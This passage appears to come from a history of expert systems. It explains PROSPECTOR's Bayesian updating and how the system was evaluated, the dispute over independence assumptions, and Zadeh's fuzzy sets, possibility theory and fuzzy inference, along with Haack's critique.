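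Like MYCIN's team, Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976) were short of data and relied on experts' judgement in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*. A collection of such judgements usually contains contradictions, so they modified the Bayesian calculation to give sensible results even when the numbers disagreed.

PROSPECTOR held its geological knowledge as a set of models, one for each class of ore deposit. Hart, Duda and Einaudi (1978), in *PROSPECTOR*, describe each model as a network of inference rules. The rules lead from what a geologist can observe in the field, through intermediate conclusions, to the statement that the region is favourable for that class of deposit. Gaschnig (1980), in *An Application of the Prospector System to DOE's National Uranium Resource Evaluation*, describes a model for uranium in the sandstones of the western United States. One of its intermediate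 conclusions concerns the sediments, and below it are separate conclusions for sediments laid down by rivers, the sea and the wind.

### Two numbers for every rule

The two numbers are likelihood ratios. LS applies when the evidence is present, and LN when it is absent:

LS = P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not H)

LN = P(not E given H) ÷ P(not E given not H)

Suppose a deposit has a prior probability of 0.01, and a rule links it to some mineral at the surface with an LS of 300 and an LN of 0.2. The prior odds are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. If the geologist finds the mineral, the odds become 300 × 0.0101 = 3.03, a probability of 3.03 ÷ 4.03, or about 0.75. If the geologist looks for the mineral and does not find it, the odds fall to 0.2 × 0.0101, and the probability to about 0.002. MYCIN had no counterpart to LN, so an expert who thought the absence of a finding was informative had to write another rule.

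When several rules bore on one hypothesis, PROSPECTOR multiplied their likelihood ratios, assuming that the findings were conditionally independent both when the hypothesis was true and when it was false. Grosof (1985), in *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability*, showed that this is the same operation as combining certainty factors under Heckerman's interpretation of them. PROSPECTOR and MYCIN treated the prior differently.

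Ten MYCIN rules with a CF of 0.3 each bring a conclusion to 0.97. In Heckerman's interpretation, each rule has a likelihood ratio of 1.43, and together they have a ratio of 35. Applied to a deposit with a prior of 0.01, the same ten rules give a probability of only 0.26. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* argues that PROSPECTOR did not share MYCIN's rapid rise towards 1 because likelihood ratios have no upper limit. The prior matters at least as much, because a ratio of 35 is not decisive when such deposits are rare. Grosof adds that either scheme can treat a prior as one more piece of evidence. A prior of 0.01 amounts to a CF of about -0.99. A program that leaves out the prior in effect starts every hypothesis at even odds.

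### Uncertain evidence and contradictory experts

Geologists are often unsure what they have seen, and each intermediate conclusion in the network is only probable. PROSPECTOR therefore needed a way to apply a rule when its evidence was uncertain.

Suppose the geologist's answer affects the probability of the deposit only through the evidence E, and gives E a new probability. By probability theory, the deposit's probability is then a weighted average of its value if E were certain (0.752 in the example) and its value if E were certainly absent (0.002). The graph of this average against the probability of E is a straight line between the two values.

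The line should also pass through the point where E and the deposit are both at their priors, because an uninformative answer should change neither. But the expert has supplied four numbers (the prior of the deposit, LS, LN and the prior of E), and any three of them determine the fourth. With a deposit prior of 0.01, an LS of 300 and an LN of 0.2, the prior of E has to be about 0.011. An expert who estimates it separately may well say 0.1, which contradicts the other three. If one site in ten has the mineral, and three-quarters of the sites with the mineral have the deposit, then at least 7.5 per cent of all sites have the deposit, not 1 per cent.

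| Probability of the evidence | Straight line | PROSPECTOR's interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 (the expert's prior) | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.377 | 0.340 |
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.752 |

Here the straight line raises the probability of the deposit when it should not. A geologist who answers "I don't know" leaves the probability of the evidence at 0.1, yet the probability of the deposit rises from 0.01 to 0.077. A geologist who thinks the mineral is probably absent, and lowers its probability from 0.1 to 0.05, still quadruples the probability of the deposit. In a network with many rules, a series of uninformative answers could produce a strong recommendation.

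Duda, Hart and Nilsson bent the line so that it passes through the expert's prior. As the probability of the evidence goes from 0 to its prior, the probability of the hypothesis rises in a straight line from its value when the evidence is absent to the hypothesis's prior. From there to 1, it rises in a second straight line, with a different slope, to its value when the evidence is present. An uninformative answer then changes nothing, and unfavourable evidence always lowers the probability. To combine several uncertain findings, PROSPECTOR converts each interpolated probability to odds and divides by the prior odds, which gives an effective likelihood ratio. At 0.5 in the table, this ratio is about 51 instead of 300. The program then multiplies the effective ratios as usual.

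An expert could easily make another contradictory judgement. A geologist may hold that a certain mineral is strong evidence for a deposit but that its absence means nothing, which suggests an LS of 300 and an LN of 1. No probabilities fit these values, because if the mineral is more common at sites with the deposit, its absence must be less common there, so LN must be below 1. The error is small when the finding is rare. A mineral present at 3 per cent of sites with the deposit and 0.01 per cent of the others has an LS of 300 and an LN of 0.97. The bent line accommodates an LN of 1 by staying flat below the prior probability of the evidence.

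Interpolation prevents the worst consequences of the expert's contradictions but does not remove them. Once the interpolation line bends, there may be no single joint distribution that matches the numbers in the network. Saffiotti writes in *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty* that likelihood ratios can come straight from an expert, but that possible inconsistencies take the method outside the formal Bayesian apparatus.

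### Fuzzy operations inside a Bayesian network

PROSPECTOR departed from probability theory more clearly in its treatment of compound conditions. The program gave a combination of findings the lowest of their probabilities when a conclusion required all of them, and the highest when any one was enough. MYCIN used the same two operations, which come from Zadeh's fuzzy set theory.

PROSPECTOR was therefore a hybrid of probability and fuzzy logic. It updated hypotheses by Bayes' theorem, passed uncertain evidence up the network by interpolation, and combined conditions using the fuzzy minimum and maximum. Accounts that describe it only as MYCIN's Bayesian rival leave out the fuzzy operations.

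*Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I* (Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues, 1986), by a group at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, measured how far the mixture strayed from correct probabilities. The group generated 800 small networks at random, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. Because they had the full joint distribution for each network, they could calculate the correct answer and give PROSPECTOR's method exact inputs, which removed human misjudgement from the test. In many of the networks, the evidence combined in perverse ways. In some, either finding alone supported the conclusion but both together counted against it, and PROSPECTOR's error on such networks often exceeded 0.5. The group judged the perverse networks to be outside the program's domain and kept 139, which they solved for 25 combinations of evidence each, or 3,475 cases.

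They applied three rules to each network: the minimum, the maximum, and the multiplication of effective likelihood ratios. Multiplication was the most accurate in 119 of the 139 networks, the minimum in 14 and the maximum in 6. With the best rule for each network, the average error was 0.014 when the two findings were independent and 0.022 when they were associated. The largest error in each network averaged 0.055 for independent findings and 0.083 for associated ones. These figures overstate the method's accuracy in practice, because a builder in the field has no correct answers to use in choosing the best rule.

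The errors grew with the strength of the evidence, so PROSPECTOR's method was most accurate when the findings hardly affected the conclusion and the method was of little use. Yadrick and colleagues constructed a case to resemble parts of the real mineral networks. The two findings had prior probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, and the conclusion had a prior of 0.05. The first finding alone raised the probability of the conclusion to 0.60, the second alone raised it to 0.70, and both together raised it to 0.95.

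If a geologist's answers leave each of two independent findings at a probability of 0.5, there is one chance in four that both are present, one in four for each alone, and one in four for neither. Averaging the conclusion's probability over these four cases gives the correct value, 0.57. PROSPECTOR instead interpolates on each finding separately, which takes the conclusion to 0.32 on the first and 0.37 on the second. These correspond to effective likelihood ratios of about 9 and 11. PROSPECTOR multiplies the ratios together and applies them to the prior, which gives 0.84, even though the geologist's answers made each finding only as likely as not.

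In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (1989), Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues had people supply the numbers, whereas Yadrick and colleagues had used perfect ones. Participants learned a simple invented subject through a series of trials, and the experimenters then randomly assigned each of them one of six methods for building an expert system. On certain types of problem, the systems built on PROSPECTOR's and EMYCIN's models were significantly less accurate than the others, which included simplified probability theory, fuzzy sets and linear regression. This result is more worrying for working geologists than Yadrick's, because MYCIN's defenders had always argued that rough, intuitive numbers would be good enough.

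### The uranium model and its designer

PROSPECTOR's builders tested it against geologists. Gaschnig explains that no objective measure of geologists' performance existed, so the builders compared each model with the expert who had designed it. Ruffin Rackley had designed the uranium model. The evaluators chose eight test regions, some that fitted the model well and some that did not, and filled in a questionnaire about the observable features of each. PROSPECTOR calculated a score from -5 to 5 for each region, and Rackley independently scored each region on the same scale from the same data.

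| Region | Rackley | PROSPECTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Ambrosia Lake | 5.00 | 4.39 |
| Shirley Basin | 4.95 | 4.13 |
| Gas Hills | 4.90 | 4.37 |
| Crooks Gap | 4.70 | 4.26 |
| Powder River | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Black Hills | 3.50 | 4.33 |
| Oil Mountain | 1.70 | 3.32 |
| Fox Hills | 1.50 | 2.17 |

The average difference was 0.69 on a ten-point scale. Gaschnig repeated the comparison for 14 sections of the model in each region, 112 comparisons in all, and the average difference was 0.70. The program was therefore reaching similar conclusions through similar intermediate steps, which is better evidence than agreement on the final score alone.

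The percentage overstates the agreement, because all of Rackley's scores lie in the upper part of the scale. A program that answered 4.5 for every region would have been off by only 1.06 on average. PROSPECTOR did separate the six good regions from the two poor ones, but it hardly distinguished among the good ones. Its scores for them span 0.27 points, while Rackley's span 1.5, and it ranked Shirley Basin last of the six where Rackley had ranked it second. The builders had also used these regions as case studies while tuning the model, so the comparison measures how well they had captured Rackley's judgement on cases he had already discussed with them, not how the model would do on new regions.

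The US Department of Energy then supplied five new regions for a pilot study, part of its national survey of uranium resources. Government geologists completed the questionnaires independently, and Rackley also completed one for each region. Three regions scored as very favourable, and one, White River, as neutral. For most regions, the scores hardly depended on who had completed the questionnaire. The scores ranged from 3.32 to 4.40 for Monument Hill and from 3.88 to 4.00 for Moorcroft.

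Northwest Gillette was the exception, scoring 3.64 and 3.42 with two sets of answers and 0.10 with another. Because PROSPECTOR reported a score for every intermediate conclusion, Gaschnig could trace the disagreement to particular parts of the model. The respondents agreed fairly well about some of the geology, but on the sediments the dissenting answers produced a score of 0.04 while the others produced 3.92 and 4.79. The geologists could then argue about those few observations and ignore their other differences. Narrowing the disagreement in this way may have been the most useful thing the program did, and it depended more on the layout of the network than on how the program combined the numbers.

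Gaschnig also changed the certainties in the input by 10 per cent and found that the output changed by only 1.2 per cent. This stability helps when field geologists disagree about what they saw. As with MYCIN's rounded certainty factors, it also means that the program's agreement with Rackley does not show that the precise arithmetic was correct. The study compared the program with geologists, and nobody drilled to check either against the uranium in the ground.

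### Molybdenum at Mount Tolman

PROSPECTOR is best known for a different case, the molybdenum deposit at Mount Tolman in Washington state. In 1982 Campbell and colleagues reported in *Science* that the program had identified a hidden part of the deposit and that drilling had confirmed this. Mining companies already knew that the mountain held molybdenum and had explored and drilled part of it. The program used data from that work to mark further ground as favourable.

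Later accounts have embellished the story. A glossary entry, *PROSPECTOR*, written to accompany the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Humans at the Heart of Algorithms*, credits the program with helping to discover a deposit worth 100 million dollars in 1984. That date is two years after the report in *Science*, and "discovering" suggests a mountain no one had explored. The prediction was a harder test than matching Rackley's opinions, because drilling could have proved it wrong. But it was a single prediction, made beside ore that geologists had already found, and one success does not show how often a high score from PROSPECTOR would lead to ore. No one established that a geologist with the same maps would have drilled elsewhere.

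By the late 1980s, according to *Prospector II*, the PROSPECTOR project had grown into a successor system to help geologists assess the mineral resources of whole regions.

### How much evidence can count

While geologists were trying the program, a dispute began over its independence assumptions. PROSPECTOR multiplies likelihood ratios on the assumption that findings are independent given the hypothesis and also given its negation. In 1981 Pednault, Zucker and Muresan examined cases with three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. They concluded that if both assumptions hold for every hypothesis, no evidence can change the probability of any of them.

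Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, refuted this with a small example that has three equally probable hypotheses and two findings. The first finding has a probability of one half under every hypothesis. The second is certain under the first hypothesis and impossible under the other two. Both independence assumptions hold for all three hypotheses, yet the second finding proves the first hypothesis. Glymour traced the error to a theorem that Pednault and colleagues had borrowed from a 1972 paper by Hussain, whose derivation contains an algebraic mistake.

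The example relied on a finding that settles everything at once, so Glymour left open whether the original claim might hold for less decisive evidence. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (Johnson 1985) showed that the claim does not hold even then, but proved the almost equally damaging result that at most one finding can change the probability of any given hypothesis. The proof for two findings needs only school algebra.

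For one hypothesis H, let h be its prior, and let a and b be the probabilities of the first and second findings given H. Let p and q be the probabilities of the two findings overall, and r the probability that both occur. Independence given H means that H and both findings occur together with probability abh. Independence given "not H" then means that

(r − abh)(1 − h) = (p − ah)(q − bh)

Multiplying out and cancelling abh² from both sides leaves

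r(1 − h) − abh = pq − pbh − qah

There is one such equation for each of the n hypotheses, and we can add them all up. The priors sum to 1, the terms abh sum to r, the terms ah to p, and the terms bh to q. The result is

(n − 2)r = (n − 2)pq

With only two hypotheses both sides are zero and nothing follows. With three or more, r must equal pq, so the findings are independent in the population as a whole. Putting pq in place of r in the equation for a single hypothesis, and dividing by h, gives

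(p − a)(q − b) = 0

One of the brackets must be zero. If a equals p, the first finding is exactly as common under H as in general, so observing it does not change the probability of H. If b equals q, the same is true of the second finding.

Johnson illustrates the result with an example that has four hypotheses. The table shows the chance of each finding under each hypothesis, and its last column shows the probability of each hypothesis when both findings are present.

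| Hypothesis | Prior | First finding | Second finding | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| D | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first finding changes the probabilities of only A and B, and the second changes those of only C and D. No hypothesis gains support from both, although an expert system is meant to combine support from many findings.

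The faulty assumption is independence given the negation, because "not H" lumps several possibilities together, as it did with MYCIN's organisms. Johnson's example is a pair of instruments measuring the same quantity with independent errors. Once we know the true value, one reading doesn't help us predict the other. If we know only that the true value is not, say, 20 degrees, the readings will still tend to agree, because both depend on the true value.

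The algebra imposed no restriction on PROSPECTOR, because Duda, Hart and Nilsson had made their assumptions for a single hypothesis and its negation. As Gaschnig describes, the program had a separate network for each class of deposit and scored each on its own. The scores for different classes did not have to add up to 1, and a region can contain more than one kind of ore. The program continued to multiply one ratio for each finding. Glymour noted that the counterexample did not address how well the updating scheme worked in practice, since the scheme also contained ad hoc rules.

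MYCIN was more vulnerable, although the dispute was not about it, because it had to choose one organism from many. Under Heckerman's interpretation of its certainty factors, Johnson's theorem allows only one finding to count for or against each organism, but MYCIN's rules routinely let several count. Its numbers for the competing organisms therefore could not all have been correct likelihood ratios.

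Johnson proposed keeping the assumption that findings are independent given each hypothesis and dropping the assumption that they are independent given its negation, as Judea Pearl had already recommended. The assumption he kept is the one behind "Idiot's Bayes", and it allows any number of findings to bear on any hypothesis. However, a rule's LS is then no longer fixed. Suppose three deposits, A, B and C, are equally probable, and a mineral occurs with probability 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The LS of the mineral for A is 0.8 divided by the average of 0.4 and 0.1, which is 3.2. If earlier evidence has already excluded C, it is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2. An expert can state the three probabilities in advance, but the ratio depends on the other evidence the program has received.

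## Fuzzy sets and inference from vague statements

The minimum and maximum that MYCIN and PROSPECTOR applied to compound conditions come from *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965), a paper about words with unclear boundaries. Zadeh observed that classes such as "tall men" and "numbers much greater than 1" have no exact test of membership. Even the class of animals has doubtful members, such as starfish and bacteria. In ordinary set theory, a thing either belongs to a set or does not, so someone has to decide the doubtful cases. Zadeh proposed sets in which membership is a matter of degree.

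### Degrees of membership

A fuzzy set has a membership function, which gives each thing a degree of membership from 0 (not a member) to 1 (a full member). For the set of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggested a degree of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500.

Suppose a man is tall to degree 0.7 and thin to degree 0.4. Zadeh finds the degree of "not tall" by subtracting from 1, which gives 0.3. "Tall and thin" takes the smaller degree, 0.4, and "tall or thin" takes the larger, 0.7. Zadeh compares the degrees to the mesh sizes of sieves. When grain must pass through two sieves, the finer one limits what gets through, and when it can pass through either, the coarser one does. There is also a formal reason for these rules, which is that the maximum gives the smallest fuzzy set containing both original sets and the minimum gives the largest one contained in both.

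Many laws of ordinary sets still hold under these definitions, but not all. For example, the man is "tall and not tall" to degree 0.3, whereas with ordinary sets the degree would be 0. Zadeh also defined a product of two fuzzy sets, which would make the man "tall and thin" to degree 0.28, so the minimum was one of several ways to define "and" from the start.

A degree of membership is not a chance, and Zadeh called the idea of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature".

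### Linguistic variables and hedges

In *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*, Zadeh (1973) wanted to describe economies and other human systems in words instead of equations. He argued that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to make statements about it that are both precise and significant. People cope by summarising in words. Zadeh therefore introduced the linguistic variable, whose values are words or phrases. Age is a linguistic variable if its values are "young", "not very young" and "old" instead of 23 or 61. Each phrase names a fuzzy set of ages. Only a few basic words need their own membership functions, because formulas derive the others from these.

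Zadeh gave one membership function for "young" in 1973 and another in 1978. The first stays at 1 up to age 25 and then falls as 1 ÷ (1 + ((age − 25) ÷ 5)²). The second falls smoothly from 1 at age 20 to 0 at age 40.

| Age | "Young" (1973) | "Young" (1978) | "Very young" (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 28 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 34 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
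| 40 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Linguists call words such as "very" and "more or less" hedges. Zadeh calculated "very" by squaring the degree and "more or less" by taking its square root, so a man who is old to degree 0.8 is very old to degree 0.64. A program can then work out longer phrases. Something exact to degree 0.6 is "not very exact" to degree 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, but "very inexact" to degree 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. English speakers would also expect "very inexact" to be the stronger criticism.

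Zadeh admitted that "very" has no well-defined meaning in everyday use and chose squaring as a simple operation that strengthens a word. One odd result is that a 20-year-old who is young to degree 1 is also very young and very, very young to degree 1, the same as a newborn baby, because squaring 1 gives 1.

### Possibility and Hans's eggs

These examples start from a person's age and ask how well the word fits, but an expert system often has the word and needs the age. Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, treated the statement "John is young" as an elastic limit on John's age. An age of 20 satisfies the limit fully, 28 to a degree of about 0.7, and 40 not at all. Zadeh took each degree as the possibility that John is that age, and called the full set of degrees a possibility distribution. "John is very young" gives lower possibilities to most ages between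 20 and 40, so it is more informative.

Zadeh illustrated the difference between possibility and probability with a man called Hans who eats eggs for breakfast. The possibility of a number of eggs is how easily Hans can eat that many, and its probability is the chance that he will.

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
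| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hans can easily eat three eggs but seldom does, so eating three has a possibility of 1 but a probability of only 0.1. The probabilities must add up to 1, while the possibilities in the table add up to 6. The probability that Hans eats two or three eggs is the sum of the probabilities for two and three, 0.9. The possibility of a group of numbers is the highest possibility of any number in the group, so the possibility that he eats five or more is 0.8.

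Zadeh connected possibility and probability loosely, through a rule of thumb and not a law. An impossible event must be improbable, but a possible event may be improbable too. To measure how well a probability distribution agrees with a possibility distribution, Zadeh multiplied each possibility by the corresponding probability and added the results. For Hans the total is 1, because he only eats numbers of eggs that he can manage easily. If he were certain to eat eight, the total would be 0.2.

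The egg example makes possibility look easier to measure than it is in other cases. We could test how easily Hans eats six eggs, but no test would measure the possibility that John is 28. Zadeh conceded that the "degree of ease" is only figurative in John's case and that our intuitions about possibility are not very reliable. His main thesis was nonetheless that the imprecision of natural language is mostly a matter of possibility, so probability theory is the wrong tool for analysing what statements mean.

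### Drawing a conclusion from a partial match

Zadeh (1979), in *Approximate Reasoning Based on Fuzzy Logic*, named the rise of expert systems as a strong impetus for theories of reasoning from imprecise premises. In ordinary logic, modus ponens derives "Y is B" from the rule "if X is A, then Y is B" only when X is A. An expert system may have a fact that is close to the premise but doesn't match it. Generalized modus ponens still draws a conclusion from such a fact, and Zadeh had set out the compositional rule of inference, a way to calculate that conclusion, in 1973.

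Take the rule "if the fever is high, then the dose is large", and suppose that a nurse reports a fever that is nearly high. To keep the arithmetic short, the temperature can be only 38, 39 or 40 degrees, and the dose only one, two or three tablets. (The figures are invented.)

| | 38° | 39° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fever | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nearly high fever | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |

| | 1 tablet | 2 tablets | 3 tablets |
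|---|---|---|---|
| Large dose | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The first step turns the rule into a table that shows how well each combination of temperature and dose agrees with it. An implication operator calculates each entry from the degree a to which the premise holds and the degree b to which the conclusion holds. In 1978 Zadeh used min(1, 1 − a + b), an operator from the many-valued logic of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. A combination agrees fully with the rule, with a value of 1, if the dose is large to at least the degree that the fever is high. Otherwise the difference between the two degrees is subtracted from 1. At 39 degrees the fever is high to degree 0.5 and one tablet is large to degree 0, so the combination gets 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

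| Łukasiewicz's operator | 1 tablet | 2 tablets | 3 tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 39° | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 40° | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The second step combines this table with the nurse's report. To find the possibility of one tablet, we consider each temperature in turn. The report gives 38 degrees a possibility of 0.3, and the rule gives one tablet a possibility of 1 at that temperature. Both have to hold, so we take the smaller, 0.3. At 39 degrees the smaller of 1 and 0.5 is 0.5, and at 40 degrees the smaller of 0.6 and 0 is 0. Any of the three temperatures might be the true one, so we take the largest of the three results, 0.5.

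For both two and three tablets, the three results are 0.3, 1 and 0.6. One tablet is therefore possible to degree 0.5, and two or three are fully possible (degree 1). This conclusion is much vaguer than "large", whose degrees were 0, 0.6 and 1, because the fact did not quite match the premise.

### The choice of operator

Now let the operator be the minimum of a and b, which Mamdani and Assilian used in their steam-engine controller. The rule's table becomes:

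| Minimum operator | 1 tablet | 2 tablets | 3 tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 39° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40° | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The second step is the same as before. Every result for one tablet is 0, and the results for both two and three tablets are 0, 0.5 and 0.6. The conclusion is 0 for one tablet and 0.6 for both two and three. With the same rule and report, one tablet was possible to degree 0.5 under Łukasiewicz's operator but is impossible under the minimum.

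In 1973 Zadeh had used a third operator, the larger of 1 − a and min(a, b), and called it tentative. The next table gives the conclusions from four facts under all three operators, with the values for one, two and three tablets in that order.

| Fact | Łukasiewicz | Minimum | Zadeh's 1973 operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fever is very high | 0.25, 0.6, 1 | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.25, 0.6, 1 |
| The fever is high | 0.5, 0.6, 1 | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.5, 0.6, 1 |
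| The fever is nearly high | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 |
| The temperature is exactly 38° | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

When the fever is high, the fact matches the premise exactly and the conclusion should be "large", with degrees 0, 0.6 and 1. Only the minimum gives this result. Zadeh had noticed in 1973 that an exact match returned the rule's conclusion only approximately when the sets were fuzzy. Łukasiewicz's operator can recover the exact conclusion if, in the second step, we replace the smaller of two degrees p and q with p + q − 1, or with 0 if that is negative. A builder's choice of operator for one step therefore restricts the choice for the other.

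The last row is a reason to prefer Łukasiewicz. At 38 degrees the fever is not high at all, so the rule does not apply and every dose should remain possible. Under the minimum no dose is possible, which makes sense only if we read the numbers as the degree to which the rule recommends each dose, since a rule that does not apply recommends nothing. A builder who uses the minimum must therefore combine rules by taking the highest value for each dose, whereas limits on what is possible are combined by taking the lowest.

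None of the three turns "very high" into "very large", which would have membership values of 0, 0.36 and 1. An expert who meant "the higher the fever, the larger the dose" would have to write more rules.

Gaines (1978), in *Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics*, gave a principled reason to prefer Łukasiewicz's operator. Gaines built a general logic of uncertainty that covers both probability and fuzzy logic, and derived the minimum, the maximum and Łukasiewicz's implication by requiring it to be truth-functional. The argument depends on accepting this requirement, and the builders of fuzzy controllers generally chose the minimum instead of Łukasiewicz's implication.

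### The same rule in MYCIN

In MYCIN, the doctor would have judged how well the patient's fever matched the rule's condition. A doctor who thought the fever was nearly high might have answered "yes (0.6)" when asked whether it was high. If the rule had a certainty factor of 0.8, MYCIN would have recorded "the dose should be large" with a factor of 0.48. With an answer of 0.2 or less, the rule would have contributed nothing. The wording of the conclusion stays the same, and only its certainty factor changes.

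The compositional rule compares the fact with the premise as part of the inference, without a cutoff. Its conclusion is a distribution with a degree for each dose. A poor match can change the shape of the distribution, as when the degree for two tablets rose from 0.6 to 1 under Łukasiewicz's operator.

With the minimum operator, the difference from MYCIN is smaller. The calculation finds the highest degree of membership at which "high" and "nearly high" overlap, which is 0.6 at 40 degrees, and lowers every degree of membership in "large" above 0.6 to 0.6. The overlap plays much the same role as the certainty factor of a premise. This method also needs much less computing because it avoids the full table for each rule. With a hundred possible temperatures and a hundred doses, that table has 10,000 entries, and a second condition with a hundred values raises the number to a million.

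The fuzzy rule "if the fever is high, then the dose is large" produces a distribution over doses, but it does not record the expert's doubt about the rule itself, as the 0.8 on a MYCIN rule did. Zadeh later tried to express this doubt with fuzzy quantifiers such as "usually". A doctor also needs a single dose rather than a distribution. One common method averages the doses, weighted by their degrees, and here it gives 2.2 tablets under Łukasiewicz's operator and 2.5 under the minimum.

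### Where the degrees come from

All the arithmetic starts from the membership functions, and Zadeh's early papers do not explain how to measure them. In 1965 Zadeh described the function for "much greater than 1" as "precise, albeit subjective". This leaves a lot of freedom, and the two definitions of "young" differ: a 25-year-old is young to degree 1 in one and 0.88 in the other. Neither paper reports asking people which ages they consider young. Zadeh acknowledged in 1978 that learning how people actually combine possibilities would take a great deal of empirical work. Gaines suggested that a degree could be the proportion of a population who answer "yes" when asked whether the word applies, which brings it close to a probability.

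Many readers have found it odd to call a man tall to degree 0.7, because a vague word seems to have no such exact value. Zadeh's answer in 1973 was to let the degrees themselves be vague. In an example about agility, Tom's degree of membership in "agile" is "medium" and Jim's is "low". But "medium" is itself a fuzzy set of numbers, which includes 0.6 to degree 1 and 0.5 to degree 0.7, so exact degrees are still needed to define the vague ones.

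### Haack's objection

The philosopher Susan Haack made this complaint in a 1979 essay, "Do We Need 'Fuzzy Logic'?". By then "fuzzy logic" had several meanings. Gaines distinguished any reasoning with vague statements, the many-valued logic of minimum and maximum, and Zadeh's system, in which the truth values are vague as well. Haack was criticizing Zadeh's system.

As Grunfeld explains in *Haack On Fuzzy Logic*, Haack divided fuzzy logic into two stages. In the first, words such as "tall" stand for fuzzy sets, and a sentence can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Logicians had studied such systems long before Zadeh, and Haack had no objection to them as logic. In the second stage, "true" and "false" become vague too. Zadeh replaced the numbers with truth values such as "very true" and "not very true", each a fuzzy set of numbers between 0 and 1.

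The formulas in the 1978 paper can be used to compare two statements about John's age. Given "John is very young", the possibility that John is 28 is 0.46. "It is very true that John is young" applies a separate membership function for "very true" to the degree of "young", and the possibility falls below 0.01, although most people would take the two statements to be close in meaning.

According to Haack, the second stage defeats the purpose of formal logic. When a program combines two of these verbal truth values, the result is often a fuzzy set that has no name, so someone has to choose the nearest phrase, a step Zadeh called linguistic approximation. Whether a conclusion follows then becomes a matter of degree and depends on the meanings the user gave to the words. Logicians had developed exact rules of inference to make checking an argument routine, but choosing a phrase brings back personal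 judgement.

Zadeh's case for accepting this loss was partly practical. He thought that restating ordinary arguments so that classical logic could handle them made them too complicated. Haack replied that the complication depends on the word. We can make "tall" precise by counting everyone over six feet as tall, which is artificial but simple. "Beautiful" is harder because it depends on many qualities at once, and fuzzy logic has the same difficulty with it. One of Zadeh's own papers has to define "beautiful" by pointing to examples, so the formal apparatus contributes nothing. Exact degrees of membership are also artificially precise, which was Zadeh's objection to classical logic.

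Haack's remaining argument was about the word "true", which Zadeh treated as applying in degrees, like "tall". Phrases such as "partly true" seem to support Zadeh, but Haack took "that is partly true" to mean that part of it is true, and "that is approximately true" to mean that the statement would be true with "approximately" added to it.

### The replies

In *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, a review of the 1996 book in which Haack reprinted the essay, Varzi thinks her complaint about complexity and artificial precision still holds after a generation of further work on fuzzy logic, and agrees that the commercial success of fuzzy technology does not answer it. But Varzi finds her argument about "true" disappointing and rejects it. Haack had written in 1979 that the argument was "only a conjecture" and needed more detailed work, and the 1996 book offered none. Ramírez (2015) goes further in *Fuzzy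 logic, truth and cognition*, arguing that recent theories of concepts significantly weaken the claim that truth has no degrees.

For expert systems, the dispute about "true" matters less than the one about precision. The fever example used fuzzy sets of temperatures and doses and did not involve truth, so it belongs only to Haack's first stage. Artificial precision is a problem even at that stage, because someone has to choose exact numbers for every membership function.

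Haack was right that fuzzy sets do not remove this arbitrariness, but they make its consequences milder. Suppose one builder defines "young" as under 30 and another as under 32. A 31-year-old is then not young by the first definition and fully young by the second. If both builders instead use Zadeh's 1978 curve, and the second shifts it two years later, the 31-year-old is young to degree 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The milder error is a practical advantage, as the trouble with MYCIN's sharp cutoff at 0.2 suggests, but it does not support Zadeh's claim that fuzzy logic is simpler.

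Degrees of truth also help with an ancient puzzle about baldness. If a man with 10,000 hairs is not bald, and losing one hair never makes a man bald, then by applying the second statement 10,000 times we conclude that a man with no hair is not bald. In classical logic one of the 10,000 steps must be false, so there must be an exact number of hairs at which baldness begins. If truth has degrees, each step can instead be slightly less than true. Gaines showed that a conclusion can be less true than its premise by no more than the rule falls short of 1. If each step is true to degree 0.9999, it can lower the degree of truth by at most 0.0001, so after 10,000 steps the conclusion's guaranteed minimum is 0.

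*Precise past--fuzzy future* (Gaines, 1983) lists this puzzle among those that degrees can resolve. The solution does not depend on fuzzy logic. Gaines worked in the general logic that also covers probability, and the same limit on the loss at each step holds when the degrees are probabilities.

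## Zadeh's proposal for expert systems

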